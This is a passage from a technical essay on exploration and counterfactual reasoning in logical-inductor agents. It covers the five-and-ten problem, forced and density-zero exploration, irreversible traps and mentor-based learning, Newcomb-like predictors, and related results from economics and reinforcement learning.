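This solves the five-and-ten problem as Garrabrant states it, but only because the payoff of each action is easy to prove. Eisenstat points out that the problem is meant as an illustration. In the cases of real interest, the agent can't prove what an action would lead to and has to generalise from experience. Suppose the ten-dollar note is in a sealed envelope, and nobody sees inside unless the agent takes it. The agent can't prove what the envelope contains, and if it has never taken such an envelope, it has no experience to generalise from.

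Another commenter, cousin_it, observed that agents with a provability oracle don't need a special rule to make them consider every action. He concluded that the problem seems to come from approximating such an agent. Eisenstat thought that learning from experience was a different kind of problem and would need new ideas.

William_S asked whether the example of a rich trader with a perverse strategy was representative. Eisenstat answered that it is hard to work out how wealth moves in a logical inductor, so researchers often consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with plenty of money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, though he called the question difficult. He compared the problem to the worry that a prior over all possible programs gives weight to some that predict well only until they can profit from misleading the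 agent.

The failure can also occur without a hostile trader. In the racetrack example, the rich trader is mistaken about one bet, and it could have earned its 99 dollars by being right about other things. The agent would make the same choices if it had no false belief and just preferred five-dollar notes.

### The same trap without a market

Demski and Garrabrant remark that it seems hard for a person to end up taking the five dollars in this way. Someone who is sure of taking the ten may have absurd beliefs about what taking the five would involve ("I'd have to be blind"), but still takes the ten. That is true when the amounts are printed on the notes, but when people have to learn what their options are worth, even a perfectly rational person can get stuck choosing the worse one.

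The economist Michael Rothschild proved a similar result about shops. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) treats a seller who does not know how many customers will pay each price as a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds. At each price, the seller learns only how well that price does. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that with a finite set of prices, a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to eventually learn the truth about demand.

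Suppose a shopkeeper has one customer a day and can charge a low price or a high one. Every customer accepts the low price, which brings a profit of 50 cents. The high price brings a profit of a dollar if the customer accepts it. Either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of customers will accept the high price, and she thinks the two possibilities equally likely. She values a dollar tomorrow at 90 cents today. Her best plan is to charge the high price until refusals outnumber sales by two, and then charge the low price forever.

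Each refusal multiplies the odds against the 80 per cent figure by four, and each sale divides them by four. She gives up when refusals are two ahead of sales, so the odds are then 16 to 1 against it. She expects another day at the high price to earn about 24 cents, compared with 50 if she gives up, and what she might learn is not worth the loss. But if 80 per cent of customers would pay the high price, there is still a (0.2/0.8)², or one in sixteen, chance that refusals ever get two ahead. If that happens, she has made no mistake, but she earns 50 cents a day forever when she could average 80.

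Francetich and Kreps (2019) write in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that, in standard problems of this type, a decision maker who discounts future rewards always has some chance of settling on a worse option. Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied a broader class of problems in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* and found that beliefs under the best policy converge, though not always to the truth. In some of their cases, the best policy leads to complete learning.

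Garrabrant's agent is more short-sighted than this shopkeeper, because it considers only the current day's payoff. Harrison and colleagues study a similarly short-sighted seller, who sets each price to earn as much as possible from the next customer. In one example, the fraction of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so sales at that price provide no evidence about which is right.

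Suppose the seller comes to give the second formula a probability of exactly two thirds. The expected fraction of buyers is then 1 − 0.5p, and the price that earns the most on average from the next customer is 1. The seller charges that price, learns nothing from the result, and so keeps charging it, earning an average of 0.5 per customer. If the first formula is right, a price of about 0.78 would earn 0.54, and if the second is right, a price of about 1.33 would earn 0.53. The seller knows that 1 is the wrong price in either case but never finds out whether to raise or lower it. Harrison and colleagues show that short-sighted sellers often end up in or near this position.

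A similar problem arises when a different person makes each decision, because no one has a reason to run an experiment that will help only those who come later. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) considers how an adviser who knows more than these people can persuade some of them to experiment anyway.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a stable situation in which each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about what would happen after moves that nobody makes can still be false. Suppose a firm can stay out of a market and earn 5, or enter it. If it enters, it earns 10 if the established firm tolerates it and nothing if the established firm starts a price war. The established firm would tolerate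 it, but the firm expects a price war and stays out every year, so it never sees evidence against its belief.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* calls such false beliefs "superstitions" and says that when a policy maker adopts a new policy because of a false belief about its effects, the results provide evidence against the belief. But if the false belief discourages the policy maker from trying anything new, the mistake may last forever. Optimism and pessimism differ in the same way in the five-and-ten problem.

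In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) examine a learner whose hypotheses do not include the truth and whose actions affect the data it sees. The learner can settle on an action only if that action is best according to the hypotheses that most closely fit the data that the action produces. More than one action may meet this condition. If an action meets a strict version of it, some initial beliefs make the learner almost certain to settle on that action. The initial division of money among traders has a similar influence on Garrabrant's agent.

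In all these cases the agent's choices determine what evidence it gets, and its false beliefs fit all of that evidence. But the shopkeeper tried the high price and gave it up because of what she saw, while Garrabrant's agent may never have taken 10. She also weighed the value of further experiments. Francetich and Kreps show in their model that a sufficiently patient decision maker who follows the best plan earns almost as much as if she had known the truth from the start. More patience would not help Garrabrant's agent, because its rule compares only today's expected payoffs.

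The shopkeeper also doesn't know a fact about her customers that she could not discover just by thinking. Garrabrant's agent could prove in a few steps that taking 10 pays more, but it chooses using only the market's conditional prices.

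## Forced exploration and what it costs

Forced exploration makes the agent take every action now and then, so bets on each action are sometimes settled, and anyone who bet on a falsehood loses money. But the exploration days have to be hard to predict. If the agent tried the ten-dollar note every hundredth day, the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem could stay out of the market on those days and hold the price down on the other ninety-nine.

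### A sentence about its own price

A deterministic program has no coin to toss, but a logical inductor can supply a substitute. For each day n, let Sₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below ε:

Sₙ ↔ Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The agent explores on the days when Sₙ is true. On those days it takes the action with the lowest price given Sₙ, which is the action it least expects of itself when it explores. On all other days it takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

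As with the earlier sentence about its own price being below 80 cents, the prices of Sₙ end up so close to the threshold that no trader can tell which side they will fall on. With ε at 0.01, a trader could buy shares worth a dollar for less than a cent if the price repeatedly fell clearly below one cent, or sell shares that never pay out if it repeatedly rose clearly above.

Looking for patterns in the calendar does not help either. If the agent explored on two per cent of Mondays, a trader could buy Sₙ for a cent every Monday and collect two cents on average. So if the agent learns each evening whether Sₙ was true, then in the long run it explores on a fraction ε of all days and the same fraction of Mondays.

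A similar argument applies to which action the agent takes when it explores. If the price of one of its k actions given Sₙ stayed below 1/k and below the others, the agent would take that action every time it explored, and anyone who had bet on it would profit. The prices given Sₙ therefore approach 1/k each, and each action gets an equal share of the explorations. In the long run the agent takes every action on at least a fraction ε/k of days. This also limits how much dividing by a small probability can magnify a pricing error. With two actions and an ε of one per cent, the error grows by a factor of at most about 200.

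Garrabrant (2020), in *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms*, describes the general trick as predicting what one will do and then doing the opposite. A program that goes left whenever the price of "it goes left" is below one half, and otherwise goes right, ends up going left about half the time. He also gives a simpler exploration rule, under which the agent takes any action whose own price has fallen below ε. (Agents that choose by searching for proofs have a counterpart, known as the chicken rule.)

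### A thousand rounds

The rich trader keeps the expected payoff of taking 10 near zero by selling contracts on that payoff for almost nothing. The contracts are void unless the agent takes 10. When the agent explores and takes 10, the trader owes nearly a dollar on each contract. The trader cannot avoid selling on exploration days because it cannot predict which days those will be. The agent takes 10 infinitely often, so the trader eventually runs out of money or stops selling, however much it had at the start.

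In the racetrack example, the agent needed to take 10 only twice before it preferred 10. Suppose ε is one per cent and, for simplicity, that the agent explores on exactly every hundredth round, alternating between 5 and 10. It then explores 10 on rounds 200 and 400, and takes 10 by choice from round 401.

| | Rounds taking 10 | Rounds taking 5 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never explores | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
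| Explores, first 1,000 rounds | 599 | 401 | 799.5 |
| Explores, each later 1,000 rounds | 995 | 5 | 997.5 |
| Always takes 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Garrabrant has the agent explore each action with probability ε, and concludes that the agent takes 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. This bound is on the lower density of taking 5, so the fraction of days so far on which the agent took 5 keeps returning to ε or below, or arbitrarily close to it, but may be higher in between. Pseudorandom choices can come in long runs if the agent is slow to learn how earlier ones turned out.

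An agent that faces a choice only once can also benefit from exploration. According to Garrabrant, its evidence about an action it would not normally take comes from simpler versions of itself that took that action while exploring.

### LIEDT and LICDT

Researchers use two agents with this exploration rule as baselines. When they are not exploring, both take the action with the highest expected payoff, but they condition on different things:

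LIEDT: Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a]

LICDT: Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ]

Logical inductor evidential decision theory (LIEDT) uses the same expectation as the original agent in the five-and-ten problem, while logical inductor causal decision theory (LICDT) uses the expectation conditional on the agent taking the action while exploring. LICDT relies on the same idea as a randomised trial. When an agent takes an action for reasons unrelated to its payoff, whatever follows should be the effect of the action.

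For an action that the agent takes only when exploring, the two expectations are the same. They can differ for the action it normally takes. Suppose action a pays 0.8 when the agent chooses it deliberately but 0.4 when it is exploring, perhaps because it is unprepared, and action b always pays 0.6. With an ε of one per cent, a LIEDT agent that normally takes a expects

(0.99 × 0.8 + 0.005 × 0.4) / 0.995,

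or about 0.798, and goes on taking it. A LICDT agent expects 0.4 from a and takes b. But a LIEDT agent that starts out taking b sees a only when exploring, so it also expects 0.4 and stays with b. (Payoffs that depend on why the agent acted become a serious problem when something else is predicting it.)

If the payoff depends only on the action, stays the same every day and is different for every action, as in the five-and-ten problem, both agents converge to taking the best action except when they explore.

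### Exploring less and less

Even after it has learned the right answer, the agent in the table loses 2.5 every 1,000 rounds. A smaller ε reduces this loss but delays the learning. With an ε of 0.1 per cent, the agent would lose only 0.25 every 1,000 rounds after learning, but it would not take 10 by choice until after round 4,000. Its total payoff would take 800,000 rounds to catch up with that of the table's agent, which explores ten times as often. In his 2020 talk, Garrabrant agreed with a questioner that the exploration rule is awful, but he thought it was the best method then available for dealing with spurious counterfactuals.

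The permanent loss disappears if the agent explores less and less often without ever stopping. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which works out an idea of Garrabrant's, requires the probability of exploring on day n to fall to zero, so that the agent's behaviour approaches the optimum. The probabilities must also sum to infinity, so that a trader who keeps making a good action look bad loses an unlimited amount.

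An exploration probability of 2⁻ⁿ on day n falls too fast. The probabilities for all days add up to one, so the agent can expect to explore only once, and a rich enough trader can afford that. A probability of 1/n meets both requirements. The agent can then expect to explore seven or eight times in the first 1,000 days and about fourteen times in the first million.

But exploring with probability 1/n is not enough if some days matter more than others. Suppose the most important decisions come on days 2, 4, 8, 16, and so on. The exploration probabilities on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on, which again add up to one, so a trader who interferes only on those days can afford the losses. According to the discussion of Garrabrant's talk, any rate that falls to zero and that traders can quickly compute has this weakness, because some sequence of days is always sparse enough for the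 rate to add up to a finite total. Under the simpler exploration rule, a second trader can even stop the agent from exploring on those days by buying just enough shares in "the agent takes 10" to keep the price slightly above the exploration threshold. The shares all turn out to be worthless, but their total cost is finite.

*Density Zero Exploration* therefore makes the agent explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that a trader could pick out. Each set X of this kind gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to one. On day n the agent explores with probability

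Σ p(X) × Xₙ,

where the sum runs over all the sets, and Xₙ is 1/k if n is the kth day in X and zero if n is not in X. On the kth day in X, this probability is at least p(X)/k, and those numbers add up to infinity. The total for day n still falls to zero as n grows, because every Xₙ does.

Suppose the powers of two have a weight of 1/100. Day 1,048,576 is the 20th power of two, so the agent has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of exploring that day, compared with less than 1 in a million under the 1/n rule. Learning may still be extremely slow, because the term for the powers of two alone would not produce one expected exploration until the agent had passed about 10⁴³ powers of two.

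*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) describes a gap in the obvious proof that such an agent keeps exploring. The proof supposes that the agent explores only finitely often on the days in some set. The price of "the agent explores" on the kth of those days is roughly proportional to 1/k, so a trader could sell a share each time, pay out on only finitely many, and make unlimited money. But if it takes a long time to learn whether the agent explored, a trader who keeps selling builds up possible debts without limit. A trader who waits for each sale to settle before making the next may sell on so few days that the prices add up to a finite amount. A constant ε would avoid this problem, because each sale would bring in about the same amount, and the total would grow without limit however long the gaps between sales.

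The post's author later judged the difficulty minor. If the delay has a computable bound, a trader can choose a sparser subset of the original days, so that each result arrives before the next day in the subset. This subset has its own positive weight, so the agent explores on the kth day of this subset with probability at least a constant divided by k. The trader can therefore wait for each result and still collect unlimited money.

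### Traps

Exploring less often does not help if an action does permanent damage. In the discussion of Garrabrant's talk, David Manheim recalled a robot from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* that never crosses the street, even when no cars are coming. It has never crossed, so it doesn't know whether it would be hit. Forced exploration would make the robot cross, but sometimes into traffic. Garrabrant calls this the obvious problem with the rule, since an agent that makes many decisions will eventually make a disastrous one while exploring.

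Suppose that one of two actions is always fatal and that explorations are independent coin tosses. An agent that explores one per cent of the time has less than a one per cent chance of surviving 1,000 days. An agent that explores with probability 1/n on day n has a 1.8 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 days and a 0.06 per cent chance of surviving a million. Its chance of surviving forever is zero, as it is on any schedule whose probabilities add up to infinity. An agent that explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n has a 58 per cent chance of surviving forever, but a rich trader can then keep it from ever learning about a good action.

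The conflict also arises for agents other than logical inductors. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general theorem about agents that learn from rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between zero and one. The environment never resets, and it can be any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. A policy's value is the expected average of its future rewards, with less weight on later ones.

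An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its value approaches with probability one the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on. For weak asymptotic optimality, the gap between the two values only has to close on average over time. Both standards are modest in that an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet them, because no policy would do better from inside the trap.

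The theorem assumes that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to a value approaching one. Then, with probability one, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. For example, the agent's destruction is inaccessible if there are no longer infinitely many recognisable occasions on which some fixed plan would destroy it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because in the real world an agent that cannot destroy itself has lost much of its power to act. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the alternative to destruction is that such occasions stop occurring regularly.

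The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries a plan only ten times in such a situation. There is a computable environment that matches the true one exactly until the eleventh try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so it has the same experiences in both environments. Because the true environment has no heaven, the agent keeps getting less than the value of one available in the second environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. If a plan it must keep trying destroys it with probability q each time, its chance of surviving m tries is at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which goes to zero.

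One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. Most people would rule the idea out from what they know about falling. A commenter on Garrabrant's talk argues that people often don't need to explore because they assume the world follows simple rules. The theorem is about agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so it does not show that an agent with narrower assumptions must explore so recklessly.

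The result also covers exploration methods more sophisticated than tossing a coin. Stuart Armstrong had suggested Thompson sampling to Garrabrant as an alternative. An agent using it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Both agents are asymptotically optimal, though Thompson sampling is so only in the weak sense, and both end up destroyed or incapacitated. Exploring with probability 1/t at step t is similarly dangerous but does not guarantee asymptotic optimality, because the agent may miss features of its environment that appear only at rare steps, such as powers of two.

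A Bayesian agent that plans ahead can decide that exploring is no longer worth the reward it gives up. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the risky action will never give a reward and a 25 per cent chance that it does so from the start. It gives each step's reward 90 per cent of the weight of the previous step's. Trying the risky action once at the start, then returning to the safe one if that fails, has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or 0.5875, which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, it puts the chance that the risky action will never give a reward at 102/103. The value of another try is then at most 0.456, so it stops exploring.

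This agent may be wrong forever, like the shopkeeper who gave up on the high price, but it has weighed what it could learn against what it could lose, which LIEDT and LICDT are too short-sighted to do.

### Asking someone who knows

Cohen advises leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted party in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the theorem. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that does this. It lets a mentor decide with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise takes the action it thinks best. If rewards beyond some fixed horizon hardly count, the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's.

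In one test, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid where some squares gave rewards and others were traps that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, while asking for help on about 7 per cent of steps. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. It is also an idealised agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment, which is far beyond a bounded agent's abilities.

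In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee that counts the damage from earlier mistakes. They start from a problem with two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can reliably choose correctly without help or prior knowledge. They measure regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point. If the mentor ends up with high reward forever and the agent with low reward forever, the agent's regret grows at every later step, whereas asymptotic optimality would not count the mistake against the agent.

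Their agent asks for help when its situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. Otherwise it follows what it has learned. This relies on an assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with a possible loss proportional to the distance between them. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than roughly

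T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both therefore become negligible as a fraction of T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension, but more than 500,000 with ten.

The agent in this result never observes rewards and learns only what the mentor would do, so it doesn't need beliefs about the payoffs of actions it doesn't take. In the five-and-ten problem, it would take 10 because the mentor did. But the guarantee measures regret only against the mentor, so if the mentor took 5, the agent could keep taking 5 with no regret. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can do better than this if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of situations and a finite list of hypotheses.

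Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of how similar two situations are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations remains an open problem. A mentor may not always be available. They suggest that an agent without one might learn caution from mistakes it can survive, as a person does after a bad case of food poisoning.

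## Predictors that cannot foresee exploration

An agent that explores may take an action because it has the highest expected payoff or because the agent is exploring. Garrabrant points out that a predictor may foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its explorations. If payoffs depend on predictions, the agent then learns by exploring only what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. It can collect plenty of accurate data this way and still end up much worse off.

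### Newcomb's problem with an equal predictor

Garrabrant changes the five-and-ten problem by adding a large reward for being predicted to take 5. The payoff on day n is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000,

where Aₙ is 5 or 10 and Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the price of "the agent takes 5" in the agent's own market. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. Dividing by 1,000 only keeps the payoff between zero and one, so the figures below leave it out.

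An agent that always takes 5 earns 105 a day (5 + 100), and one that always takes 10 earns 10. But on any single day the price is the same whichever action the agent takes, so taking 10 pays 5 more. The table shows the payoffs for an agent that explores on one per cent of days, choosing each action equally often when it does.

| | Price of "takes 5" | Payoff when it takes 5 | Payoff when it takes 10 | Average payoff |
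|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally takes 5 | 0.995 | 104.5 | 109.5 | 104.5 |
| Normally takes 10 | 0.005 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Suppose the agent usually takes 5 at first. About once in 200 days it explores by taking 10, and receives 109.5 instead of 104.5. Traders who bet that 10 pays more win each time, until the agent comes to prefer 10. But the market can predict a deliberate choice, so the price of "takes 5" falls to 0.005 and the agent's payoff falls to 10.5.

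The agent does not go back to taking 5, even though it used to earn 104.5 that way. It can see the current price, and all its experience fits the rule that the payoff is the action plus 100 times the price. A trader who uses this rule will beat one who relies on old averages, so the agent expects only 5.5 from taking 5, and that is what it gets when it explores 5. It keeps taking 10 and earns about 94 a day less than it did at the start. LIEDT and LICDT both end up taking 10, because the payoff at a given price is the same whether or not the agent is exploring.

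If the predictor could foresee explorations, the agent would learn that taking 5 is better, since exploring 5 would pay 105 and exploring 10 would pay 10. Even weak foresight would be enough, because taking 5 looks better once the price of "takes 5" averages more than 0.05 higher on days when the agent explores 5 than on days when it explores 10. But exploration defeats the rich trader only if the market cannot predict it, and that unpredictability also keeps the price difference close to zero.

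### An opponent that imitates the agent

Garrabrant describes a similar failure in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The opponent cooperates with probability p, its estimate of the chance that the agent will cooperate. The agent expects 3p from cooperating and 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from defecting.

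Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever p is. If the agent starts out cooperating, its occasional exploratory defections earn nearly 4 instead of nearly 3, so it learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this, and both end up earning about 1. The agent sees its opponent cooperating less and less, but its explorations give it no reason to connect this with its own choices.

An exact copy of the agent, given the same inputs, would explore at the same times and in the same way. Exploratory defection would then earn 1 and exploratory cooperation 3, so the agent would learn to cooperate. An opponent that predicts the agent's habits but not its explorations harms the agent more than one that predicts both.

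*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in programs that learn from rewards, without a betting market. In one example, a self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, and the results may well favour careful driving. But if many such cars are on the road and people learn that they are always careful, other drivers may cut them off, making journeys much longer and removing some of the safety benefit.

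In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the agent is to take each action but not which one it will take. An agent that always takes one box earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 5. For any fixed prediction, though, taking both boxes earns 5 more. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps exploring, estimates its rewards accurately in the long run and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. Every action a ratifiable policy uses has the highest expected reward given that policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, so such a learner can't settle on taking one.

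A learner may also never settle on one choice. Suppose a simple learner explores on one per cent of rounds and, after each round, moves its estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the reward it got. It normally takes one box, from which it expects about 9.9, and it expects 9.5 from taking both. When it explores by taking both, it gets 15, which raises its estimate for both boxes to 10.05. It then takes both on purpose, but the predictor foresees this, so the learner gets only 5. The estimate drops back to about 9.5, and the learner returns to one box, usually for about a hundred rounds. It earns nearly 10 a round because it never works out how its reward depends on the prediction. If it had started by taking both boxes and expecting little from one, it would nearly always have found the single box empty when it explored, and it would have kept taking both.

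### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can do just as badly when the predictor is weaker than itself. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, which Gary Drescher described, the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor has done. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* gives a version for logical inductors in which the predictor uses the previous day's prices. If the agent takes one box, its payoff is

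1,000,000 × Pₙ₋₁(the agent takes one box),

and if it takes both, it gets 1,000 more.

If the agent nearly always takes one box, it gets about $1,000,000. But when it explores by taking both, it gets about $1,001,000, because yesterday's price did not reflect the exploration. The agent therefore learns to take both boxes, and the predictor comes to predict this. The agent ends up with about $1,000 a day, plus a small amount that the predictor puts in the box because the agent sometimes explores.

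The problem also arises for agents that choose by searching for proofs. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases, using Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. ZFC is stronger, and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. In the favourable case, the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to some length. The agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that it will. It can therefore prove that taking one box yields a million dollars, so it takes one box.

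The other case swaps the two systems. The predictor searches through ZFC proofs up to a certain length, while the agent searches through Peano arithmetic without a limit. The agent can now go through the predictor's whole search and prove what is in the box. It then proves that taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more, and takes both. But the predictor can prove beforehand that the agent will do this, so it leaves the box empty.

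A commenter on the post noted that the agent in this second case does not know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes might be right. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent could prove that taking one box would yield nothing, but not that it would yield a million.

### Conditionals and counterfactuals

Problems like these motivate the slogan that conditionals are not counterfactuals. In Garrabrant's problem, an agent that normally takes 5 has a conditional expectation of 109.5 for taking 10. This accurately estimates what it gets on the days it takes 10, and no trader can profit by betting against it. But if the agent normally took 10, it would get about 10.5.

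*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* asks whether an agent could learn counterfactuals by betting on them directly. It considers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which one box always holds a dollar and the other holds ten dollars if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes one box. Some traders believe that the agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so they expect 10p dollars from taking one box and 1 + 10p from taking both. Others believe that the prediction matches the choice, so they expect 10 dollars from taking one box and 1 from taking both.

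When p is close to zero or one, both groups expect nearly the same payoff from the action the agent will probably take, so the result does not show which group is right. When p is one half, the first group expects 5 dollars from taking one box and 6 from taking both, while the second still expects 10 and 1. If the agent takes one box, it gets 10 dollars, as the second group expected. With conditional contracts, the second group makes money on its bet about taking one box and gets its stake back on its bet about taking both.

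If the traders bet instead on what each action would pay whether or not the agent takes it, bets on the actions it doesn't take remain open. Suppose the first group has most of the money. It sees that the box contained ten dollars and concludes that taking both would have paid 11. Nobody can check this, so the price may stay near 11 forever, and the traders who bet on 1 probably lose their money. The post argues that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones, because otherwise someone could make a Dutch book against the agent.

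Conditional contracts favour the second group here because the predictor is perfect. With Garrabrant's equal predictor, these contracts would keep rewarding traders that bet that choosing 10 pays 5 more than choosing 5.

### Whether taking the ten is a mistake

A causal decision theorist would say that Garrabrant's agent is right to end up taking 10, because the prediction is already fixed when it acts and taking 10 pays 5 more whatever the prediction was. An agent that always takes 5 is richer because it faces a better prediction, but it still gives up 5 a day. *On Functional Decision Theory* takes the same view of a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. It argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra thousand dollars, even though most people who do so leave with only a thousand and nearly all who take one box leave with a million.

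Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree because, as *On Functional Decision Theory* explains, they think the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good it is for the agent. Taking 10 counts as an error only if we accept something like this view and compare whole ways of behaving, each with the predictions it leads to, rather than two actions once the prediction is fixed.

A programmer deciding which agent to put into Garrabrant's problem would make that comparison and choose one that takes 5. Demski and Garrabrant observe that correct counterfactuals seem easy to write down from outside a problem, because someone outside can treat the problem as a function of the agent and try different agents in it. An agent inside the problem can't do this. They don't think calling counterfactuals subjective resolves the matter, since intelligent agents in the real world somehow manage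 to make decisions.

Even a causal decision theorist might recommend taking 5 if the agent cares about later days. Suppose the predictor used only the fraction of the last hundred days on which the agent took 5. Taking 5 today would lower today's payoff by 5 but raise the payoff on each of the next hundred days by 1. Garrabrant's agent cares only about today's payoff, so it ignores these later gains. The causal defence is strongest for such an agent, or for one that faces the choice only once.

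### Exploring at an early stage

An obvious remedy is to explore in a way that predictors can foresee. *Predictable Exploration* describes two difficulties. If the agent's own market can also foresee the exploration, it assigns almost no probability to the actions the agent is not about to take, and its expectations for those actions become unreliable again. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that explores by predictably cooperating may encourage its opponent to defect.

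For the problem with the opponent, the post suggests exploring whole policies, such as cooperating slightly more often than one expects the other player to. For the problem with the agent's own market, it suggests making decisions with the market's prices from an earlier stage. Those prices do not reveal when the agent will explore, but a predictor can predict this by running the market for longer.

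*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* applies this idea to Agent Simulates Predictor. On day n, the agent uses prices from a much earlier day k, when its action was still uncertain. Sentences about their own day-k prices determine whether the agent explores and, if so, which action it takes. If an action has become too improbable by day n to condition on, the agent uses the payoff it expected on day k conditional on taking that action while exploring.

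The predictor uses the prices from day n − 1, so it foresees these explorations. When the agent explores by taking both boxes, it finds the opaque box empty and gets 1,000 dollars. When it explores by taking one box, it gets a million. It therefore learns to take one box. (Asymptotic decision theory also gets this problem right, by a different method.)

The agent still needs a suitable value of k. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) uses an early market to choose how the agent will respond to later prices, and suggests the logarithm of n as one possible early stage. On day one million, the agent would rely on prices from about day 14. The early stage has to be late enough for the prices to be sensible, but early enough for the predictor to work out what the agent decided. abramdemski calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose the early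 stage.

In the discussion of *Predictable Exploration*, one commenter argues that the trick suits logical inductors better than agents that rely on proofs. An early market can learn from experience to trust a more powerful predictor. An agent that relies on proofs would have to check that the predictor is reliable at a stage early enough for the predictor to foresee its choice, and there is probably no such stage.

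### Blurring what the agent has learned

Early prices leave out everything the agent has learned since. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* illustrates this by adding a million dollars to the payoff for taking both boxes on days when a sentence X is true. To the predictor, X is like a fair coin toss, but the agent knows on day n whether it is true. If the agent takes both boxes only when X is true, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of one half and puts 500,000 dollars in the box every day.

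When X is false, the agent expects 500,000 dollars from taking one box. It estimates the value of taking both from its beliefs on day k, when it did not know whether X was true. It expects an empty box, the usual 1,000 dollars and an even chance of the extra million, for an expected total of 501,000 dollars. It therefore takes both boxes even when X is false.

To avoid this, the agent can compute its day-k expectation once for X true and once for X false, then weight the results by the probability of X on day n. When X is false, it now expects only 1,000 dollars from taking both boxes, so it takes one. When X is true, it expects 1,501,000 dollars from taking both and 1,000,000 from taking one, so it takes both. It earns 1,000,500 dollars a day on average, slightly more than if it always took one box.

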